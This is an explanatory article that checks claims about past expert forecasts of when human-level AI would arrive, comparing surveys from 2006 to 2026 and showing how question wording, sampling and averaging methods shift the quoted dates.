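# Did experts really once say advanced AI was centuries away?

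## The claim and how it can be checked

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast when AI will reach human level, meaning that machines can do the full range of mental work that people can do. They first made these forecasts in speeches and books, and later also in surveys that ask hundreds or thousands of specialists for dates and probabilities. Most of the dates have moved closer in recent years, and many writers now describe the shift as one from a century away to almost here.

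Two examples show the usual form of the claim. In 2025 the popular science website ZME Science wrote, "Just a decade ago, many researchers believed AGI was a century away." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) The other example comes from an advertisement for a talk on 30 September 2024 by Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who predicted human-level machines by 2029. According to the notice for the session, MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), experts twenty-five years earlier had thought computers would need 100 years to reach human-level intelligence.

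ZME's sentence is about 2015 and implies an expected date for advanced AI of around 2115, while the event notice is about 1999 and implies about 2099. If both were right, the expected date moved sixteen years later between 1999 and 2015, and moved earlier only after that. Neither text names a survey or a researcher who held the view. The notice is probably based on a story Kurzweil tells about a gathering of experts at Stanford. ZME was reporting on an analysis of 8,590 predictions. That analysis, as quoted in a repost at Mediastreet, reported that shortly before the rise of large language models (systems such as GPT-4, which learn from huge amounts of text), scientists expected advanced AI around 2060.

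The 2015 claim is easier to check because researchers ran surveys shortly before and after that year. The evidence for 1999 is thinner because the modern run of surveys begins in 2006, which leaves only individuals' dated statements and recollections. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI, recalls that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". His memory of the mood may well be accurate, but it doesn't include a forecast date, and people who dismissed the research were not necessarily predicting that it would take a hundred years.

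"Many researchers" is also loose enough to cover several statements that can be true or false separately. The weakest is that some experts put human-level AI a century or more away. A handful of quotations would establish this, and it would say little about the field, since a large group nearly always includes people with very late dates. Even in 2023, at least 15% of the AI researchers who gave a date for even odds on machines being able to do every occupation put it 200 years or more ahead, according to figures in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

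The claim that most experts said this is much stronger than the claim that some did. Nobody can question every expert, so in practice it becomes a claim about the median answer in a survey, which is the middle one when the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. If the median is a hundred years away, at least half of the respondents said a century or more. Whether the respondents resemble the rest of the field is a separate question, and the answer is hard to establish.

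The claim may instead come from the answers to one particular question, and one survey does contain a match. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they would do so in every occupation within 122 years. Someone who remembers only the occupations figure can cite a respectable paper to say that experts in the mid-2010s thought full automation was more than a century away, while someone who remembers only the tasks figure will find that statement absurd.

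Some people make the opposite claim, that researchers have always promised human-level AI within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects failed forecasts to support this claim, beginning with the 1950s and 1960s. ZME Science printed the best known of them, Herbert Simon's from 1965, in the paragraph after its line about the century.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

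AGI has no settled definition. Musser found researchers who think it arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so in a 2023 essay, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly general system would not need to take in the entire internet first. Forecasters need a more exact definition if their predictions are to be scored. For a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specified a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

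Two other terms come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives the full definitions.

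High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL are decades apart in every survey round for which Grace and colleagues compare them. The researchers do not know why, since an occupation seems to be a set of tasks and the two dates would therefore be expected to be close.

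Surveys define the abbreviation HLMI differently. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) follows an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in using it for a computer able to do most people's jobs no worse than a typical person would. "Most" and "typical" set a lower bar than the other surveys' "every" and "better and more cheaply", so the dates from the two families of surveys are not directly comparable.

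As of December 2026, AI has passed many of the milestones that older forecasts placed far in the future, though not the most distant ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, records that by September systems scored 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could come as soon as 2027. But robotics lags, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, and that alone keeps the "every task" and "every occupation" milestones out of reach for now.

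### The 50% year, the median and the mean

Most headlines about these surveys report a 50% year: the year by which a person, or a group, gives the event an even chance of having happened. It is easy to misread as the year in which they expect it. Someone with a 50% year of 2060 thinks it just as likely that the event comes later, perhaps much later. Walsh's survey of early 2017 shows how much room this leaves. The median AI expert there gave a 50% year of 2061 and a 90% year of 2109. So the same people could go down in memory as expecting human-level AI in about 44 years or as wanting some 90 years before they would be nearly sure of it. (The last dated option on Walsh's form was 2100, with "after 2100" and "never" beyond it, so the figure of 2109 depends on some assumption about what "after 2100" meant.)

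A quoted date can also leave out a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. For a forecaster with exactly those views, the unconditional 50% year is later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so that year falls between the two.

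A group's forecast also depends on whether its answers are combined using the median or the mean. Suppose three respondents give 50% years of 2035, 2060 and 2200. The median is the middle answer, 2060, and the mean is the sum divided by three, about 2098. A newspaper could report that the group expects human-level AI around 2060 or near the end of the century, and the arithmetic would be correct either way. If the most doubtful respondent said 3000 instead of 2200, the mean would rise to 2365 while the median stayed at 2060.

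Real data show the same problem, but worse. When the 2023 ESPAI asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean, in Adamczewski's tabulation, was 1,310. Roughly 850 people answered in that form, so a single reply of one million years would add nearly 1,200 years to the mean. A mean of dates is close to useless here because there is a limit to how early a date can be but none to how late.

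The ESPAI researchers therefore average probabilities instead. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The researchers fit a smooth rising curve, a gamma distribution, to these three points. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always pass through all three. For each calendar year, the researchers then take the mean of the probabilities from everyone's curves. These means form the aggregate forecast, and its 50% year is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%.

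In the example with three respondents, suppose the person with the early date gives 80% by 2060 and the person with the late date gives 5%. The middle person gives 50%, as the example assumes. The average for 2060 is 45%, and the group's curve reaches 50% a little after that. The person with the late date still makes the group's date later, but the effect is limited because a probability cannot fall below zero, whether that person's own date is 2200 or 3000.

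Grace and colleagues combined the 2023 answers in a reasonable way, but it is one of several. They took the mean probability in each year and kept the questions about tasks and occupations separate. The combined probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski pooled the two sets of questions and took the median instead of the mean, which gave 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and would prefer that nobody reduce the results to a single year. When checking claims about the past, a quoted date can be compared with others only if it comes with its question, its probability and its method of averaging.

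### Who counts as an expert

The claim also needs to name the experts who made the forecast, or at least describe them. The large surveys question researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers are a broad group who know the technology and have less of a stake in AGI than the people trying to build it. But Grace and colleagues concede that these respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have given little thought to when advanced AI will arrive.

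Walsh asked three groups the same question at the same time, so differences in wording or date can't explain the differences in their answers. The median 50% year was 2061 for 200 authors from two AI conferences, 2065 for 101 robotics specialists, and 2039 for readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. These readers had chosen to click on a story about AI beating people, so they may have been keener on AI than the general public. Still, the experts' medians were more than twenty years later than the readers', which is evidence against the idea that experts expect advanced AI sooner than other people do.

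It also affects how to interpret the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. That survey's median 50% year was 2040, almost the same as for Walsh's lay readers. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The AGI delegates replied at a higher rate (64%, against 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates. Walsh suspected that a less committed sample would be more cautious. The later dates in 2017 fit that suspicion, especially since advances in deep learning between the two surveys might have been expected to lead to earlier dates. However, because these were separate surveys, something other than who was sampled could explain part of the difference.

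In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran a cleaner test by giving the same survey to people at three conferences, two on AI in general and one on human-level AI (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, and the conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast.

Experts could also be defined by eminence. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a distinction for leading researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". "More than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 300, so the poll can neither confirm nor refute the claim about a century.

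The remaining groups are company leaders and professional forecasters. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compared the years by which various groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. As of January 2025, leaders of AI companies said 2026. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, said about 2047. The leaders can see models that the public cannot, and they have products to sell. The superforecasters had no such motive, but they knew less about AI and answered before ChatGPT appeared. Because the groups were asked at different times and, to some extent, about different definitions, the twenty-year gap can't be attributed only to the kind of expert. Superforecasters also don't always give later dates than other groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

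AI Impacts (2015) counted 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI in a list last updated in 2023. Most participants seem to have been experts in AI or related areas, but AI Impacts also mentions "a large contingent of others".

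## Small polls of researchers, 2006 to 2018

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that gave the field its name. In a multiple-choice poll, the organizers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". "More than 50 years" got 41% of the votes, and "never" got another 41%. No other direct question about human-level AI between 2006 and 2018 drew such sceptical answers.

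AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* lists the number of voters as unknown, which was long a reason to distrust the result. But Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published tallies obtained from the organizers. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and 23 chose one of the three shorter options. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median voter, the 62nd, chose "more than 50 years". That voter expected such machines after 2056, but the form did not let voters specify whether they meant 2070 or 2400.

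The audience included many prominent researchers, among them every living participant in the 1956 workshop, but also a few theoreticians and some graduate students whom DARPA, the US defense research agency, had paid to attend. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the number of graduate and postdoctoral students at several dozen. The tallies do not separate the students' votes from those of the senior researchers.

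The question's wording is a bigger problem than its audience. As the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has pointed out, voters may have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Someone who thought that machines would one day do all human work but never feel anything could honestly answer "never". Another vote on the same day suggests that the phrase affected the answers. The organizers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 who answered, only 14% said "never", and 46% chose a date within 50 years. Understanding has to come before building, which would explain somewhat earlier dates. It doesn't easily explain why 41% ruled out the machine forever when only 14% ruled out the knowledge needed to make it, unless many of them thought "every other aspect" included more than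 human thought.

A year later the futurist Bruce Klein ran an online poll that asked, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and got very different answers. Of the 888 people who replied, about half gave a date before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. Surpassing human intelligence sounds harder than matching it, so the earlier dates are probably due to who responded rather than the wording. The respondents were "friends" of some unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, describe them as mostly AI optimists. Klein had more respondents than anyone else who ran a poll in this period, but a larger sample doesn't correct for that bias.

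### Asking the people who were trying to build it

Between 2009 and 2011, most polls were of people at conferences on AGI or its consequences. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research.

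The researchers asked when AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), do as well as a third-grade pupil, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human ability. For the Turing test, the median participant gave a 10% chance by 2020, an even chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median years for an even chance were 2030 for third-grade ability and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

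None of the milestones is quite the same as human-level AI. When some participants asked which Turing test the question meant, the researchers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Participants disagreed about the order of the milestones. Some expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, since a machine posing as a person would have to fake human quirks and hide its superior abilities. When asked to imagine funding of $100 billion a year, participants moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought that so much money would slow the work down.

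These people had thought about the question far more than most AI researchers, but they were also likely to give early dates. According to AI Impacts, this is because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career, and because people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. Two years later, the same kind of audience was, if anything, more hopeful. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants in the AGI-11 conference, and 60 of more than 200 registrants answered. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100.

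Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described the AGI-09 results as broadly in line with both AI@50 and Klein's poll. The description fits Klein's poll, but it is strange for AI@50, where four out of five voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never".

In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees at a winter conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, and 35 people responded, about 41% of those present. Most were philosophers, computer scientists or AI researchers. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a system has human-level intelligence if it can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", and they counted social skills, common sense and creative scientific work among these. They asked for the years by which the chance of such a system would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

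The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Two respondents thought the milestone impossible, and three more put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. Among those who gave dates, the middle half of the 50% years ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the respondents were self-selected, and that some had come in groups that presumably shared views.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

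In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups. They thought the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" would put some people off and tie the questionnaire to a particular camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead. The bar they set for it was "most human professions", which Walsh later adopted. They asked for the years by which the probability of such intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming science continued without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

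The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where technical work was rare and sceptics of AI were common. Of 88 people, 43 answered, and the median year by which they gave advanced AI a 50% chance was 2048. From the AGI conferences in Oxford, 72 of 111 people answered, with a median of 2040. The median was 2050 for both the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, where only 26 of about 250 members replied, and the 29 people who answered from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The median years for a 90% chance ranged from 2065 for the AGI group to 2093 for the Greek researchers.

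Across all 170 responses, the median year was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The 2040 median is earlier than the medians of three of the four groups because the AGI delegates gave more than two-fifths of the answers. Müller and Bostrom's own summary, "around 2040-2050", describes the groups better than the single year does.

An error seems to have hidden some of this from readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reproduces the book's figures, which give medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the same people. The book's numbers match those for all respondents combined, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The mistake makes the most cited authors seem to expect an even chance as early as the AGI delegates did.

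Non-response could have mattered much more. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many people like Dreyfus stayed away, the medians are too early. To test this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the most cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Only three did. The two cited authors gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the third person gave a later one. These replies don't suggest that many sceptics stayed away, but because the other 25 never answered, they are very weak evidence against it.

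Those who did reply had complaints too, which Müller collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Mark Bishop suspected that the sample was too optimistic. Rolf Pfeifer was unsure what "most human professions" meant, since new professions keep appearing. An anonymous respondent noted that if a separate program for each job was enough, the target might already have been met, depending on how finely professions are divided. Still, few respondents ticked "never". Seven (4%) did so for the 50% year, and 28 for the 90% year.

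### Measuring the distance already covered

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts direct questions about dates. According to AI Impacts, he thinks people are overconfident about abstract, distant things, and points out that they give different timescales when someone rephrases the question. Since 2012 he has asked researchers with about twenty years in a subfield how far it has come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he first gave his own guess of 5 to 10% for work on probability, with no noticeable acceleration. He asked other experts informally, in various social settings, and most gave answers below 10%.

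Such an answer can be turned into a forecast by assuming the pace stays the same. If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. For 10% that is 20/0.10 = 200 years, and for 5% it is 20/0.05 = 400 years. These totals include the 20 years already gone, so 180 to 380 years remain.

The method is attractive because it asks experts about something they have watched happen, so they don't have to imagine a machine that doesn't exist. But it assumes that they can place human ability on a scale where equal steps take equal time. It also treats subfields as advancing independently, when a single technique can advance many of them at once. Above all, it assumes that progress continues at a constant pace.

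Even a modest acceleration would shorten these forecasts greatly. Suppose a subfield makes twice as much progress in each 20-year period as in the one before. That is a speed-up of about 3.5% a year, which an expert could easily fail to notice. A subfield that has come 10% of the way would cover another 20% in the next two decades and 40% in the two after that, bringing it to 70%. It would finish the remaining 30% within the following decade, a little under 50 years from the start of the forecast, instead of the 180 years needed at a constant pace. A subfield that has come only 5% of the way would need not quite 70 years instead of 380.

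It is not entirely clear how many of Hanson's experts saw acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* says that only one did, in the slowest-moving subfield. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the share at 44% of those who answered the question, presumably after more people had replied.

The same page reports that the 2016 ESPAI included similar questions. Extrapolating from all the answers gave 36 years to human-level AI, while using only the answers of people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield gave 142 years. The second calculation is closer to Hanson's procedure. The gap probably reflects the period each person looked back on, since a researcher who had joined the field in 2011 had seen little except the boom in deep learning. Of the ESPAI respondents, 67% said that progress was accelerating. In either case, the "centuries" come from multiplying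 the experts' answers, and none of the experts had to endorse the result.

### The fellows' poll and the argument over it

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose "in the next 10-25 years", and the rest chose "in more than 25 years" or "never". According to Walsh, the respondents included prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

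Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as an answer to Bostrom, whose figures he thought came from the wrong people. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and objected to being counted as unworried.

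Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two sets of results agree. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of even human-level AI, so most people asked about superintelligence would naturally pick "more than 25 years". They added that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom himself thought the medians in his surveys left too little probability for late dates. In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an insulting comment about Bostrom but maintained that the poll had offered unique data.

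Dafoe and Russell were right about the dates. One Fellow did comment that it would take "way, way, way more than" the 25 years on the form, as the news site BioEdge reported, but there is no way to know how many others would have agreed.

### Later dates in 2017 and 2018

The experts' 50% years in Walsh's survey of early 2017 were more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's combined figure of 2040. Much of this apparent shift comes from the weight of the AGI delegates in the combined figure. Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had said 2050, only eleven years earlier than the 2061 given by Walsh's AI authors.

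Walsh asked his respondents about dates only after they had judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. On average, the AI authors picked 31 and the roboticists 29. So people who put the 50% year in the 2060s doubted that machines would soon do most professions, but still thought computers might soon threaten more than two-fifths of the jobs on the list.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues got 164 complete responses to their 2018 survey at three conferences. They asked about human tasks, defined as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do", and avoided every term for human-level AI. Respondents estimated the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a given share of these tasks as well as a typical human. For the higher shares, they answered once for many specialized systems together and once for a single, broadly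 capable system.

The median forecast was an even chance that specialized systems could do half of all human tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the median was also 50 years, or 2068, for an even chance, and 100 years for a 90% chance. The same group's median forecasts for an even chance therefore ranged from 10 to 50 years, depending on how much human work was included. Fifteen respondents gave answers that the researchers took to mean "never" for at least one scenario.

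The gap between the conferences was also large. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' regression, which controlled for job, region and gender, people at the human-level AI conference expected a wait for the broad 99% system a little less than half as long as other respondents did (assuming the model used the natural logarithm). That difference is larger than the gap between most of the polls in this period, so a difference of ten or twenty years between two polls may reflect only who was surveyed.

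### Which polls put human-level AI centuries away

The table leaves out 10% years, and gives a 90% year only where the researchers asked for one.

| Year | Group | Number | Question | Median 50% year, or shares | Median 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | AI@50 audience | 123 | Earliest date for simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never | – |
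| 2007 | Klein's online contacts | 888 | When AI will surpass human-level intelligence | About half before 2050 | – |
| 2009 | AGI-09 attendees (Baum and colleagues) | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | Oxford winter conference (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 35 | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 2150 |
| 2011 | AGI-11 attendees | 60 | When AGI will appear | Nearly half before 2030, nearly 90% before 2100 | – |
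| 2012–13 | Four groups (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 2075 |
| From 2012 | Experts asked by Hanson | About 10 | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Mostly under 10%, or 200 years and more at a constant pace | – |
| 2016 | AAAI Fellows (Etzioni) | 80 | When "we" will achieve superintelligence | 7.5% in 10–25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never | – |
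| 2017 | AI authors (Walsh) | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2017 | Roboticists (Walsh) | 101 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2065 | 2118 |
| 2018 | Attendees at three conferences (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 164 | 99% of paid tasks, by one system | 2068 | 2118 |

Only Hanson's row supports "centuries", and it relies on a calculation that would no longer hold if progress sped up modestly. The last dated option in the AI@50 and Etzioni polls had no upper limit, so answers there could mean centuries, but they could equally mean sixty years. Every row with a median 50% year contradicts the claim, with medians 27 to 50 years after the poll. A 2005 poll, just before this period, came closer to a century. Its 26 respondents, who had contributed to reports on emerging technologies, gave a median of 2085 for machines equivalent to the human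 brain, though few of them worked in AI.

Support for a single century is easier to find and appears in the last column. The Oxford attendees, Walsh's experts and the 2018 conference-goers thought it would take between 92 and 139 years to reach a 90% chance of advanced AI. Of the Oxford attendees who named a year for that 90% chance, a quarter chose 2250 or later.

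## The large surveys since 2016 and their two different answers

None of the small polls between 2006 and 2018 produced a 50% year more than a century away. The 2016 round of the ESPAI did, but only for occupations (122 years), not for tasks (45 years). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that later rounds repeated the questions in nearly identical words, so both dates can be followed over time.

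In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Offering $50 had brought in substantially more replies in a pilot, so they offered it to everyone.

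Each respondent answered only part of the questionnaire and was randomly assigned either the HLMI question, about tasks, or the FAOL question, about occupations. In 2023, the HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question received 774.

Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of two question formats for the whole survey. Half were given fixed probabilities and wrote down how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake from an earlier round that the researchers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

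Because respondents were randomly assigned, those asked about occupations should have held much the same views, on average, as those asked about tasks. If the two groups gave very different dates, the questions or their context must have caused the difference.

### From three answers to one curve

The researchers first cleaned the data. When people had entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, such as "2033" instead of 10, the researchers subtracted 2023. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years. They also removed answers in which the probability fell over time, since an event cannot become less likely to have happened.

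In the 2023 survey's fixed-probabilities format, the median answers about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these answers. The researchers would choose the gamma curve that minimizes the squared gaps between its probabilities and the stated ones. A curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years fits well, giving 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

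In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. No gamma curve passes through all three points, but one comes fairly close, with roughly 13%, 26% and 50%. Now that both respondents have a curve, their answers can be averaged despite the different formats. About 27 years ahead, the first curve is at roughly 64% and the second at roughly 36%. The mean is 50%, so the pair's joint 50% year is about 27 years away. The real aggregate is calculated the same way, using all the respondents' curves.

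The two imaginary respondents also show how much the format matters, since one reaches an even chance after 20 years and the other after 40. In the full data, Grace and colleagues found that the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which makes the published date of 2047 a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

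Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. He found that the gamma curves fitted more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points each respondent gave. This hardly changed the aggregate, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

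The group's curve depends heavily on whether it uses the mean or the median of people's probabilities in each year. The median curve starts lower and ends higher. The answers about occupations show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves are close to zero, and a minority of high ones pull the mean up. By 2500, most people's curves are near 100%, and a minority who still see little chance pull the mean down. Around 2080 and 2100, the curves form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average of about 50% describes very few respondents.

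The stubborn minority has an even larger effect on the later dates. When Adamczewski applied the original method to the occupations question, the combined probability did not reach 80% until 2843. For tasks, it reached 80% in 2110. Someone could quote the 2843 date to claim that the 2023 survey predicted "centuries", but the same method gives a 50% chance of the same event by the early 2100s.

Another way to combine probabilities, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the first person's answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, even though that person now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it for the main result because many people had answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer like that can force the average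 to 0% or 100%.

He prefers to summarize his pooled forecast as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He pools the questions about tasks and occupations because readers given two headline dates will pick the one that suits them. In a small check of articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Pooling makes sense for somebody who needs one forecast, but it is less useful for checking a claim about the past, because such claims nearly always rest on one question or the other.

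### The dates in each round

The table uses the figures Grace and colleagues published in their comparison of the survey rounds. Each wait starts from the year of its survey.

| Round | Answers on tasks | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | Answers on occupations | FAOL, 10% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 (45 years) | 97 | 2036 | 2138 (122 years) |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 (38 years) | 202 | 2050 | 2164 (142 years) |
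| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 (24 years) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 (93 years) |

"More than a century" accurately describes the researchers' combined forecasts for occupations in 2016 and 2022, but not in 2023. It is wrong for tasks in every round, because those forecasts were all under fifty years.

Even the true version rests on few people's answers, 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022. It also describes a combined curve, which can differ a lot from what a typical researcher wrote. In 2023, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put an even chance of FAOL 70 years away, compared with 93 years on the combined curve. So the 2016 figure does not prove that most of the 97 named a date more than a century away.

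AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in 2026. The report's title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. Because of the long delay, the 2023 figures stayed in use. In early 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey.

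Sources often disagree by a year or more about the same round, mostly for minor technical reasons. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for tasks as 2059. Grace and colleagues later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data cleaning, but they also describe the forecast as 37 years away, which again gives 2059. For occupations in the 2016 survey, the original paper's abstract rounded 122 years to 120, which changes the date from 2138 to 2136. Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 survey's date for occupations using the published method and got 2110 instead of 2116.

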